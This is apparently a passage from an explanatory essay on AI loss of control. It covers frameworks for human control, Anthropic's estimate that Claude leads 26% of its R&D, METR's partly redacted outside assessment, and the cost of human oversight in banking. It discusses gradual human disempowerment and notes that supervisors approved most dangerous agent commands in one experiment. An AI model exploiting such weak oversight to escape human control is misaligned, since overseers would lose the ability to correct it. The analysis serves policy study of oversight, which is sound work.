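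But being outside the loop isn't always a loss. Most lifts no longer have operators, and passengers still reach the floor they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control roughly as this ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupted the food supply.

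Chin and colleagues list four conditions for control. Whoever is in control must be able to:

- set goals and change them later
- observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene
- cope with whatever gets in the way
- keep the goals of the different parts of the system compatible.

They add that control always depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The Dutch politicians who wanted tougher action against fraud got it, while the parents lost control of their finances. A company can control its products even when its industry has no control over its own direction.

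Groups find these conditions harder to meet than individuals do, because their members have their own goals, as Uber's engineers and managers did. Humanity as a whole has trouble even with the first condition. For example, the governments in Geneva could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and AI did not cause this failure.

A board or a parliament can therefore keep control by setting goals and reviewing results, but only if it can judge the results. The lift passenger can do this easily, because she knows at once if she is on the wrong floor. But the farming cooperative's board could have read its analyst's report carefully without noticing how much depended on the choice of productivity measure.

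Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-run institutions may become so complex that people need more AI to review them. Such a review is useful only if some of its evidence comes from outside the system, such as whether applicants the bank approved at random repaid their loans.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

AI companies are a good test of these ideas because they are delegating AI development to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track this. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Campbell (2026) also reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

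If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic changed how it works very quickly, but people at the company did not necessarily lose control, or even lead less work than before. If total work doubled from 100 units to 200, for example, the work that people led would have risen from 99 units to 148, and Claude's from 1 to 52. People's share would have fallen even though they led more work.

The figure also doesn't measure how good the supervision was. In Anthropic's own experiment, testers supervising an agent approved most of the dangerous commands. To assess control, we would need to know how often people at Anthropic redirected or stopped Claude's work, and whether they noticed when it went wrong. People could still be firmly in control with a large share if they chose the research questions and could check the answers, and even a small share could be worrying if it included the most important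 decisions.

Anthropic measures how well people oversee AI agents separately from how much of the research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can check such figures. Outsiders need this access because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up work inside a company.

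One outside evaluation has shown how difficult this is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

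METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The redactions are a small example of competition making control harder. The public needs evidence to judge whether a company is in control, and the company has a commercial reason to withhold it. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if AI developers coordinated on the pace of development, as its chief executive has proposed. So even if Anthropic fully controls its own research, competition may determine how fast it feels it has to go.

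### Does competition punish institutions that keep people deciding?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that hand decisions to AI. Whether this happens depends on what the oversight costs and who pays for the mistakes. Suppose a bank spends €5 on checking each refusal, its software is wrong in 2% of refusals, and the checker catches 40% of those mistakes. Checking 100 refusals costs €500 and corrects 0.8 mistakes, which is €625 per correction. (This leaves out any mistakes the checker introduces.)

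If a mistaken refusal costs the bank €300 in lost profit and the applicant €2,000, the check is worthwhile for society but not for the bank. A competitor that drops it will have lower costs. The law can correct this by making banks pay for the harm or by requiring all of them to check.

If the software improves until it is wrong in only 0.5% of refusals, each correction costs €2,500, which is more than the total harm of €2,300. Even a bank that cared about applicants as much as itself would have good reason to drop the check. An institution could remove nearly all its human decision-makers through a series of individually sensible choices like this one. The calculation leaves out the collective loss if nobody at any bank can still judge a loan or refuse to carry out a policy. That loss is hard to price, and no single bank causes much of it.

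Companies can also fall behind their competitors if they remove people too early. After the fatal crash, Uber suspended testing for months, then put the second person back in its cars. But a fatal crash is easy to notice and trace to a company, while a bank's mistaken refusals may never be discovered.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, taxing revenue from AI, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading a rule when the automation it forbids is more valuable, and countries with strict rules may fall behind those without them. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of human control.

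Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, people may keep making many of the decisions that involve conflicting values for longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

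Gradual disempowerment could still happen if change is slow, but people would have time to strengthen the laws and institutions that protect them when their labour matters less. Kapoor and colleagues call for this kind of institutional reform. However, governments also change slowly. Only four EU countries met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, although member states had about two years to prepare. By contrast, Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.
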